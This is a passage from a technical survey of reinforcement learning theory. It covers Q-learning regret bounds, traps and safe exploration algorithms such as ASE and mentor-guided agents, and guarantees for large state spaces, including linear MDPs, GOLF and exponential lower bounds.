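V_ref is a reference estimate that the agent rarely changes. The agent can average V_ref(s′) over many visits, since old samples don't go out of date. It needs recent visits only to estimate the difference V − V_ref. If values range up to 10 but the reference is accurate to within 1, the noise from the recent visits shrinks by about a factor of ten.

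With this method, Q-learning achieves the optimal regret of √(SAH³K), but the guarantee holds only after an initial period. As of November 2026, Chen and colleagues name a 2021 algorithm by Li and colleagues as the most sample-efficient one without a model. Its initial period is of order SA times a polynomial in H. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any method can be optimal at every sample size, as MVP is, while using less memory than a model needs.

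### Tasks that never end

The same learning rate works with discounted rewards if H is on the order of the effective horizon. The ∞-UCB algorithm combines this learning rate with a bonus, and Neustroev and de Weerdt list its regret as growing with √(SAT), ignoring factors of the horizon.

In the state with one worthless action and γ = 0.99, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/(n + 1) needs 2 × 10³⁰ trials to halve its initial estimate. With a rate of (H + 1)/(H + n) and H = 100, it needs about 100, ignoring the bonus. Delayed Q-learning needs about 69 batches, because each batch lowers the estimate by only about one per cent.

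Even with a good learning rate, plain Q-learning uses more data than necessary. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that has a simulator and doesn't have to explore. To estimate all values to within ε, Q-learning needs on the order of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, while a model-based method needs SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³). For γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times as many. Q-learning with the usual learning rates does need this many samples, measured by mean squared error, on one MDP with only four states and two actions, so the extra factor isn't due to a weak proof.

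The common explanation is that the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The larger of the two estimates is then 5.5 on average. Q-learning passes this excess back with every update. With only one action, there is no maximum to take and the extra factor disappears. Because the excess is optimistic, it doesn't make the agent neglect good actions, but the agent needs more data to remove it.

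Average reward is harder because there is no horizon from which to set the learning rate. One option is to treat the task as discounted, with γ close to 1. This changes the agent's objective slightly and loses reward roughly proportional to 1 − γ per step. Longer runs need γ closer to 1 to keep the total loss small, but this lengthens the effective horizon and slows learning. If discounted regret grew as √(T/(1 − γ)), for example, the best compromise would be 1 − γ = T^(−1/3), with total regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

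### Memory and computation

Strehl and Li define a model-free algorithm as one whose memory always grows more slowly than S²A, the space needed to store an MDP. They admit the definition is somewhat unintuitive, but it avoids arguments about what counts as a model. Delayed Q-learning, for instance, could be said to use a model. Strehl and colleagues point out that its update is the same as planning one step ahead with a small model built from the last m samples, which the agent then discards.

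With 1,000 states and 4 actions, Delayed Q-learning stores a few numbers for each of 4,000 state-action pairs, while R-max may need up to four million transition counts. The difference is smaller in many environments. If each pair can lead to at most five states, a model that stores only observed transitions needs at most 20,000 counts.

Delayed Q-learning also does very little computation per step. If it keeps the actions in each state sorted by estimated value, the time per step grows only with the logarithm of A. UCBVI's computing time averages on the order of S²A per step. R-max falls in between, because on most steps it only records what happened. If all estimates start at V_max, it has to plan only when the last of a state's actions reaches m tries, at most S times in a run. Each plan takes many passes over the whole model, so R-max may pause for a long time on a few steps, whereas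 Delayed Q-learning never does.

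## Traps: environments in which a mistake cannot be undone

All the algorithms discussed so far, with or without a model, learn what an action does by taking it. Neither a visit count nor a confidence bound helps if the first try takes the agent somewhere it can't leave. An agent can trap itself this way while its PAC-MDP guarantee still holds.

### One bad step and unlimited regret

Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the start state offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is, so taking it forever is worth 5. The other action gives 0 and leads to a trap, a state the agent can never leave and where every action gives 0.

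An optimistic agent starts with both estimates at 10. Once it has learned what the safe action does, that estimate is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, while the estimate for the other action is still 10. The agent therefore tries the other action and enters the trap, which it can never leave.

In the trap, every policy has the optimal value, V* = 0, so the agent is optimal at every later step. If it enters the trap on its first step, its sample complexity is 1. If it takes the safe action first, for however long, its sample complexity is at most 38. This is because, k safe steps before the mistake, the agent falls short of the optimum by 5 × 0.9ᵏ, which is above ε = 0.1 only for k up to 37. But its regret against always taking the safe action reaches 500 a thousand steps after the mistake and 500,000 after a million.

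*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes a milder trap, a "True Safe Island" that does the agent no harm but has no safe way out. An agent that stays there forever can still meet the PAC-MDP criterion, because the best safe policy from the island also stays on it.

### Assuming that there are no traps

Kearns and Singh first prove E3's average-reward guarantee for unichain MDPs, in which each policy has the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. The trap example isn't unichain, because always taking the safe action earns 0.5 per step from the start state and nothing from the trap.

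To cover other MDPs, Kearns and Singh lower the benchmark. The discounted guarantee needs no change, since it already compares the agent only with the best policy from the state where it halts. For average reward, they suggest either making the same comparison or judging each policy by its long-run average from its worst starting state. In the example, every policy earns nothing when it starts in the trap, so the second benchmark is zero, and an agent in the trap meets it.

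Brafman and Tennenholtz also use the worst starting state for R-max, and concede that this may seem to make the task too easy. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't tell that an action is good until it has compared that action with the others, so it can learn to behave well only in states it can visit many times. They consider their results mainly interesting in irreducible games, where every state is reachable from every other whatever fixed strategies the players use.

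For UCRL2, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker assumption, that the environment has a finite diameter D. This means that for any two states, some policy gets the agent from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Their regret compares the agent's reward with what an optimal policy would earn on its own path, rather than from the states the agent has reached, so it would include everything the agent loses in a trap. They write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, because an agent that explores a bad region may need D steps to get back.

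Suppose the agent escapes from the trap with probability p at each step. The diameter D is then 1/p, and each fall into the trap loses 0.5/p reward on average, or 500 for p = 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's regret bound after T steps is DS√(AT). With two states (S = 2), two actions (A = 2) and p = 0.001, the bound takes 8 million steps to drop below T, the largest possible regret. For p = 0.000001, it takes 8 trillion. At p = 0, the diameter is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound.

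| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Irreducible | Under every fixed policy, the agent can get from any state to any other |
| Unichain | Every fixed policy has the same long-run behaviour from all starting states |
| Communicating (finite diameter) | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second |
| Weakly communicating | The same, except for some states that the agent leaves for good under every policy |

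Each of these assumptions makes the best long-run average reward the same from every state, so no mistake can lower it permanently.

Weakly communicating MDPs matter because a designer's list of states often includes some that never occur. In the taxi problem, a standard test, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination are unreachable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows that UCRL's regret grows linearly in such problems. The algorithm assumes that unseen states give the maximum reward and that it has some chance of reaching them, so it keeps trying to reach them indefinitely.

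TUCRL, the algorithm of Fruit and colleagues, rules out transitions from a state-action pair to unseen states once the agent has tried that pair more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t. For 20 pairs and a million steps, that is about 224 tries. The threshold rises with t, so the agent reconsiders such transitions from time to time, and its regret over T steps grows as √T. They also prove that no algorithm can both learn in polynomial time when the missing state is hard to reach and have logarithmic regret when it is unreachable. The agent can't tell which is the case until it has seen the state.

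"Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes" describes its algorithm, TUCRL, as efficient in any finite MDP, but its theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The guarantee therefore covers MDPs with unreachable states but not those with traps the agent can enter. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent starts in a state to which it can't return.

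Episodic tasks satisfy this condition automatically, because every episode ends in a reset. With H = 10, the agent loses at most 5 units of reward by falling into the trap, and it can use what it learned in later episodes. Resets are free in a simulator, but resetting a real robot that has driven off a cliff means buying a new one, and the regret bound doesn't include that expense.

### Whether any learner could do better

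A second environment makes Brafman and Tennenholtz's argument exact. It is the same as the first, except that the risky action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The safe action has the same results in both environments, so the agent can't find out which one it is in without taking the risky action.

Let q be the probability that an agent that has seen only the safe action ever takes the other one. The agent eventually loses 0.5 per step with probability q in the environment with the trap, and with probability 1 − q in the environment without it. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.25 per step in one of the two, so no learner can have sublinear regret in both. An optimistic agent has q = 1 and does perfectly in the environment without the trap, while a cautious agent has q = 0 and does perfectly in the one with it.

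So a learner that knows nothing, has no help and must compete with the best policy from the start needs some assumption. But designers often know something about the environment. If the second environment has probability P, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 10 × P = 9P and the safe one is worth 5, so the risky action is better only if P is above 5/9, but an optimistic agent takes the risky action even if P is one in a million.

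Brafman and Tennenholtz overstate their case when they call their benchmark "the only reasonable choice". One could instead compare the agent with the best policy that never takes an irreversible step, a standard that does not become easier to meet once the agent is in a trap.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general negative result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. The value of such an agent approaches, with probability 1, the best achievable from its current position in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time or never repeat a state. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) had introduced Inq, an agent that meets this standard when its horizon is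 bounded.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. A value close to the maximum would mean near-maximal rewards from then on. If the assumption holds, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on, the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

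The proof starts from the fact that the agent can't rule out any computable environment. If the agent stopped trying some sequence of actions, there would be a computable environment that had looked the same so far, but in which one more try would have brought maximal rewards forever. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, so it has to keep trying every sequence for which opportunities recur. If a sequence destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the agent survives a thousand tries with probability 0.00004.

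Like the PAC-MDP criterion, this standard counts an agent in a trap as optimal. Cohen and colleagues stress that even such a weak standard leads to ruin. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, but this definition also covers harmless cases, such as a chess program, which they say the word wouldn't suit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to R-max, which has a guarantee only for finite MDPs and can give up an action after m tries. But that limit gives little protection in practice. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a trap and otherwise returns the agent to the start, an agent that keeps trying it will almost certainly be trapped within 1,000 tries, and the proofs require m to be much larger than that.

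An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior can stop exploring earlier. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5, while a second gives 0 until an unknown time step and 1 from then on. The prior probability that this change never comes is one half. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action once early on is worthwhile. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103, and further tests are no longer worth the lost reward. Such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because the change may come later, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

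### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore with any degree of optimism, provided that it can probably return to its home state. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a single return policy would bring it back with probability at least δ. The agent calculates this probability from its belief, a distribution over possible MDPs.

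The agent must be able to choose the return policy using only what it knows. Suppose the way back from a state is either up or left, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is fatal. A return path certainly exists, but entering that state is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which direction leads back.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that the agent can check efficiently. Any policy that meets this condition is safe if the agent's belief about the environment is right, though some safe policies may not meet it.

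The agent must also be able to learn about a state-action pair before trying it, which a table with unrelated entries doesn't allow. In the tests, the agent sees the heights of nearby squares. It can go down any cliff but can't climb a steep one. In a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, an optimistic explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. It reduced the entropy of its map, the measure of how much it had learned, by 3,214 units in 15,000 steps. With the condition, the reduction was 7,680 units at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The safety condition improved exploration here, although a looser condition was better than a strict one.

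*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar guarantee with less computation. The agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, but the method assumes that actions have deterministic results. Neither approach is designed to earn near-optimal reward.

### Safety and near-optimality together

Roderick and colleagues' Safe-PAC-MDP criterion keeps the PAC-MDP limit on bad steps but measures them against the best safe policy. It also requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action. The 1 − δ applies to the whole run because a high probability of safety at each step is not enough. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for a thousand steps.

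The best safe policy uses only state-action pairs from which the agent can certainly return to its initial safe region without danger. This excludes moves with no way back, even those that lead to better states. In the second environment above, the agent would take the safe action forever.

To make the criterion achievable, Roderick and colleagues give the agent a lot of knowledge:

- the reward of every pair, with negative rewards marking immediate danger
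- an initial set of safe pairs among which it can move freely
- a lower limit τ on every transition probability that isn't zero
- analogies, which limit how much the transition probabilities of two pairs can differ

One example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground. Each step has the same result there as on the high rope, so the walker can learn to cross the high rope without risking a fall from it.

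Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) first computes an optimistic policy, as MBIE does, and lists every state-action pair the policy might visit. If all of these pairs are in the safe set, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, ASE searches for possible ways back to the safe set from the first pairs outside it. The agent then tries safe pairs that are analogous to those on the way back.

The agent uses the limit τ to decide when it has practised enough. If its estimated probabilities are accurate to within less than τ, any next state with an estimated probability of zero must be impossible. The agent can then identify every state an action could lead to, and add the action to the safe set if every outcome leaves a safe way back. If it can learn nothing more from analogous pairs, it marks the action as unsafe and plans again. With ten states, τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001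 per pair, reaching the required accuracy takes about 44,000 practice tries when the analogy is as loose as the proof allows.

The proof also assumes that the agent can travel between safe states in polynomial time, and that the safe set always contains good enough analogies for the agent to work out the next route back. The second assumption is strong, but without it the agent could get stuck in a small safe region even though a better one was reachable.

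Under these assumptions, requiring safety does not necessarily worsen the bound. Suppose S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If travel takes at most ten steps and τ is at least 0.001, ASE's bound is 2 × 10¹¹ bad steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. R-max has the same bound, though ASE is compared only with the best safe policy. If travel takes 100 steps, ASE's bound rises to 2 × 10¹⁴.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game in which a bad jump can doom the agent. They gave the other algorithms the same analogies. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each algorithm entered.

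| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Versions of R-max and ε-greedy restricted to the safe set also avoided all unsafe states, but they took many more suboptimal steps than ASE, which explored only in the direction of its optimistic policy.

### Asking for help or doing nothing

A mentor can supply knowledge about traps while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy for finite MDPs in which the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite, even with traps.

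For general environments, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor act whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. The probability that it defers falls to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered one. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief about which action is best.

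*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that follows an ordinary learning algorithm in states similar to ones it has already asked a mentor about, and asks the mentor in all others. Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for this agent because its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of its chances at each step. If regret counts expected catastrophes, a regret of √T allows a thousand of them in a million steps. The goal is therefore subconstant regret, where the total over the whole run approaches zero as the run gets longer.

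*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor but lets the agent abstain on any input instead of following a baseline policy, whose errors can be arbitrarily harmful. The agent experiments only on inputs close enough to familiar ones that an error can't be catastrophic. When inputs are independent draws from one distribution, this gives sublinear expected regret, though the bound grows exponentially with the input's dimension. Plaut proves that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

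## Large state spaces: the structure that a guarantee needs

The bounds so far, including those for agents that avoid traps, apply to environments whose states fit in a table. Many agents observe their state as a list of features, and fifty binary features give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible states. If an agent visited these states uniformly at random, the probability that it would visit any state twice in a million visits would be about 1 in 2,000.

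In such an environment, R-max never tries any state-action pair m times. Its model predicts the maximum reward for every action in every state, so it chooses every action by its tie-breaking rule. Better tabular algorithms don't help much. With two actions and episodes of ten steps, MVP's regret bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, which would take 700,000 years at a thousand episodes per second.

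The lower bounds for tables also grow with S and hold for every algorithm. They come from environments in which an agent that tries one state-action pair learns nothing about any other. A guarantee for a large state space therefore has to assume some connection between pairs, and this assumption changes what it means for a pair to be known.

### Counting something other than states

In a factored MDP, each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the current state. Suppose there are 50 binary features and four actions, and each next-state feature depends on the action and three current features. Those three features have eight possible settings, so the agent needs 32 probabilities per feature, or 1,600 in total. A table would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ state-action pairs.

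Kearns and Koller (1999) adapted E3 to this setting in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*. A pair is known when the agent has enough data for each of the 50 probabilities that determine its next state. An escape therefore adds an observation to at least one probability that still needs data. If each probability needs m observations, at most 1,600m escapes can occur, by the same pigeonhole argument as before.

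The agent has to know in advance which features affect which. It also has to plan over 10¹⁵ states, and the optimal values may have no compact form even if the transitions do. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of results in this area, calls this planning problem "really hard". Kearns and Koller assume that the agent has a planning method.

In *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) instead assume a distance between state-action pairs, with nearby pairs behaving alike. A pair is known once the agent has tried m pairs within some distance α of it. If we divide the space into regions in which no two pairs are more than α apart, every pair in a region is known after m tries there, so the number of escapes is at most m times the number of regions. The smallest number of such regions that cover the space, called its covering number,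 replaces SA.

This works well in few dimensions. If a state consists of two coordinates between 0 and 1, and each region is 0.2 wide, then 25 regions per action are enough. Ten coordinates need about 10 million regions per action, and 50 need about 10³⁵.

### Learners that report when they do not know

In *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK), Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) separated the question of what counts as known from the method of exploration. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time. For each, it either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know" and then sees the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a polynomial bound.

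An R-max agent can use any such learner as its model. The agent treats a state-action pair as known if the learner predicts its outcome, and otherwise values the pair at V_max. The limit on the learner's "I don't know" answers then replaces SAm as the limit on escapes.

For example, suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 50 features, without noise. The learner can predict the outcome for any input that is a linear combination of earlier inputs, so it outputs "I don't know" at most 50 times.

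The KWIK requirement is stricter than the usual ones in machine learning. Suppose exactly one of 2ⁿ passwords opens a door. A learner that predicts failure for every password makes only one mistake, on the right one. A KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times. An exploring agent needs the stricter standard because it would have no reason to try any password if its learner confidently predicted failure for all of them.

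### Linear MDPs

When outcomes are noisy, a new input can lie partly in directions where the agent has plenty of data and partly in directions where it has less. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) based an exploration bonus on how well the agent's data cover the input.

They study episodic tasks of H steps in which each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s,a) of d features. In a linear MDP, both the mean reward and the probability of each next state are linear in these features:

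R(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ and T(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a) · μ(s′)

The agent doesn't know θ or μ. One can picture d unknown lotteries over next states, with the features giving the proportions in which an action mixes them. There may be infinitely many states, in which case no finite amount of data would reveal μ completely. But the agent only has to predict the average value of the next state, and for *any* value function V this average is linear in the features:

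Σ T(s,a,s′) · V(s′) = φ(s,a) · Σ μ(s′)V(s′)

The agent can therefore estimate values by linear regression. This is what LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) does. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the feature vectors from earlier visits to step h, and let yᵢ be the reward plus the estimated value of the next state on visit i. The agent picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors plus |w|², which gives

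w = Λ⁻¹ · Σ φᵢyᵢ, where Λ = I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

To derive the bonus, suppose for the moment that yᵢ equals φᵢ · w° plus independent noise ηᵢ with standard deviation σ. For a new pair with features φ, the prediction error is

φ · w − φ · w° = φᵀΛ⁻¹ · Σ φᵢηᵢ − φᵀΛ⁻¹w°

The noise term has variance σ² · φᵀΛ⁻¹(Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)Λ⁻¹φ. The matrix in the middle is Λ − I, so this variance is at most σ² · φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The other term, which comes from the penalty |w|², is at most |w°| · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both errors therefore scale with the same quantity, and the agent adds a multiple of it to its estimate:

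Q(s,a) = min(φ · w + β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H)

In a table, each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Λ is then diagonal, and the bonus for a pair with n visits is β/√(n + 1). In general, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective number of visits.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the agent has tried pairs with features (1, 0) 99 times and pairs with features (0, 1) 3 times. Λ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

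| Features φ | Actual tries | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | Effective visits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10β |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50β |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.16 | 6.1 | 0.40β |

The agent has never tried a state-action pair with features (0.6, 0.8), but its data on other pairs count for as much as six visits to such a pair. If it now tries one once, the bonus for pairs with features (0, 1) falls from 0.50β to 0.46β. In the tabular case, the agent would have learned nothing about other pairs from that try.

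The noise in the regression targets isn't independent, because the targets include value estimates computed from the same data. The proof therefore bounds the error for every value function that LSVI-UCB could produce. Each function depends on d weights and a d-by-d matrix, so a bound that holds for all of them requires β of order dH, ignoring logarithms. With this β, the usual induction from the last step back to the first shows that all estimates stay at or above Q*.

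The pigeonhole count also has an equivalent. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the values of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ that the agent encounters at a given step h over K episodes add up to at most 2d · ln(1 + K), which is about 1,400 for d = 50 and a million episodes. The agent can therefore meet a pair with fewer than 100 effective visits at most 140,000 times at each step, however many states there are.

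Up to logarithms, LSVI-UCB's regret is at most √(d³H⁴K). For d = 50 and H = 10, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after 12.5 million episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduced the bound to d√(H³K) with LSVI-UCB++, which weights observations by their estimated variance and seldom changes its value estimates. The new bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms and falls below the largest possible regret after about 25,000 episodes.

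These figures depend on the strong assumption that transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. Suppose a door opens only when two switches are both on. The probability that it opens is 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four settings, and no weighted sum of the two switches gives these values. The designer can add the product of the switches as a feature. But if any two of 50 features might interact, the designer has to add 1,225 products, and even LSVI-UCB++ then needs about 16 million episodes before its bound is informative.

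### Choosing the most favourable value function

The agent can also start from a class of candidate value functions of any form, such as all those that a given formula can represent. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, give an algorithm for this called GOLF. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps every candidate that is consistent with its data.
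2. Among these, it picks the one that promises the highest value from the start state.
3. It acts greedily on that candidate for the whole episode and adds the results to its data.

GOLF is optimistic because it chooses the most favourable candidate, so it needs no bonus. To check a candidate f, it compares f's value at each step with a target, the observed reward plus f's own value for the next state. These targets are noisy, so even Q* would not match them exactly. GOLF therefore keeps f if its squared error is close to the smallest that any function in the class could achieve on the same targets.

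The proof assumes that the class contains Q* (realizability) and that an exact update of any candidate gives another function in the class (completeness). With high probability, Q* then passes every check, so the chosen candidate's predicted value is at least V*.

If the candidate value function overestimates the value of its greedy policy, its Bellman residual (the amount by which an exact update would lower an estimate) must be large somewhere. This overestimate equals the sum of the average residuals along the policy's path. An episode that returns less than the estimate therefore takes the agent to states where the candidate is wrong, and enough data from such episodes will eliminate it.

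The remaining question is how often the agent can do worse than it predicted. Russo and Van Roy's *eluder dimension* addresses a similar question for single inputs. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ on that one. It is about d for linear functions of d features, SA for a table, and almost 2ⁿ for the password example.

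The *Bellman eluder dimension* applies this idea to residuals and to whole policies. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, for each policy, some candidate has a large average residual under that policy but small ones under the earlier policies. A policy then counts as known when every candidate consistent with the agent's data is nearly accurate on the states and actions that the policy visits.

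If the rewards in an episode total at most 1, GOLF's regret over K episodes is at most of order H√(D · K · ln N), ignoring further logarithms, where D is this dimension and N is the number of candidates in the class. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, and squaring N only doubles ln N. For infinite classes, a covering number replaces N.

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) had introduced a related measure, the Bellman rank. This is the rank of a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate, where each entry is the candidate's average residual under that policy. If the rank is 3, the residuals under three well-chosen policies determine those under all the others. The paper's algorithm, OLIVE, needs a number of episodes polynomial in the rank and doesn't require completeness. But it needs more data than GOLF and has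 no guarantee of sublinear regret. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi prove that the Bellman eluder dimension is low if the Bellman rank is low or, given completeness, if the class of candidates has a low eluder dimension.

### When only Q* is linear

LSVI-UCB requires linear transitions, a much stronger condition than a linear Q*. The weaker condition is not enough, even though an agent needs only Q* to act optimally and d numbers would describe it. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proved this for environments with very many actions, but its proof used actions whose values differ by exponentially small amounts. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that a linear Q* is still not enough when the best action in every state is clearly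 better than the rest.

Their environment has m states, m actions and a final state in which the game is over. Each action i has a vector vᵢ of length 1, and these vectors are almost perpendicular, with inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. One secret action, a*, is best everywhere. In state i, the actions have these effects before the last step:

- Action a* gives a reward of vᵢ · v_{a*} + 1/3 and ends the game. (In state a*, it has the same effect as action i.)
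- Action i gives 1/8 and ends the game.
- Any other action j leads to state j with probability p = vᵢ · vⱼ + 1/3 and otherwise ends the game. It also has a small negative reward of −p/3.

State j has a value of vⱼ · v_{a*} + 1/3. Action j reaches it with probability p, and the negative reward cancels the 1/3, so

Q*(i, j) = p · (vⱼ · v_{a*} + 1/3) − p/3 = p · (vⱼ · v_{a*})

This is linear in the known vector p · vⱼ, with v_{a*} as the unknown weights. An extra feature handles the remaining cases.

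The agent can learn about a* only by guessing it, with probability 1/m per guess, or by surviving until the last step, where the rewards depend on v_{a*}. But the game ends with probability at least one half at every step, so the agent survives 19 moves in at most about one in 500,000 episodes. Optimism doesn't help, because any untried action could be a* and each failure rules out only one.

The number of almost perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with d, so the number of samples the agent needs is exponential in the smaller of d and H. But the constants in the proof are small, so it guarantees a million actions only when d is about 4,000.

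With a simulator, the agent could go straight to the last step and work out v_{a*} from about d rewards. A simulator hardly reduces the worst-case amount of data in tabular problems, but here it reduces it exponentially. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) derives an exponential bound for linear Q* from a general measure of how hard a problem is to explore, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to this environment.

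The result depends on having many actions. According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022), polynomially many samples are enough for learning with a linear Q* if the number of actions is a small constant, but exponential lower bounds apply once there are more actions than features. If V* is also linear, polynomially many samples are enough for any number of actions.

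### Enough data but too little computing time

An agent with enough data to find a good policy may still be unable to compute one. GOLF has no efficient method in general for picking the most favourable candidate, and the corresponding problem for OLIVE is NP-hard in the worst case. Kane and colleagues prove that unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy in every environment with linear Q* and V*, even when transitions are deterministic and there are only two actions.

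Kane and colleagues turn a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an MDP. The goal in 3-SAT is to set v true-or-false variables so that they satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The puzzles used here have at most one solution, w*. A state consists of a setting w of the variables and the number of steps l taken so far. The agent is shown a clause that w violates, and each of its three actions flips one of the variables in that clause. A small change reduces the three actions to two. Since w* satisfies the clause, at least one of the flips brings the agent closer to w*. Reaching w* ends the game and gives a reward of 1 with high probability.

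With suitable rewards, the optimal value of a state is

V* = (1 − (l + dist(w, w*))/(H + v))ʳ

where dist counts the variables on which w and w* differ. This distance is linear in w*, so V* is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w*. It is therefore linear in about 2vʳ features, whose unknown weights are products of entries of w*. Because transitions are deterministic, Q* is linear too.

For this formula to hold everywhere, the last step must also give a small reward, which the agent could use to learn about w*. With v = 100, r = 2 and H = 10,000, the agent receives this reward with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. For any given polynomial-time algorithm, a large enough r makes the reward too rare to find, so in practice the agent has to solve the puzzle to earn anything. An agent that did so efficiently would also solve 3-SAT efficiently, which would make every problem in NP efficiently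 solvable.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this to a running time exponential in d and H, under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi, 2025) finds similar hardness when the values of all policies in a set are linear, not just those of the optimal policy.

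*Linear Bellman completeness* lies between these cases and linear MDPs. It is the condition that an exact update of any linear value function is also linear. LSVI-UCB's bonus fails under this condition because √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) isn't linear in φ, so the exact update of an estimate that includes the bonus may lie outside the class. A linear MDP avoids this problem because the update of *any* function is linear. Choosing the most favourable candidate still works statistically, but it requires the agent to solve an intractable optimisation problem, as Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*.

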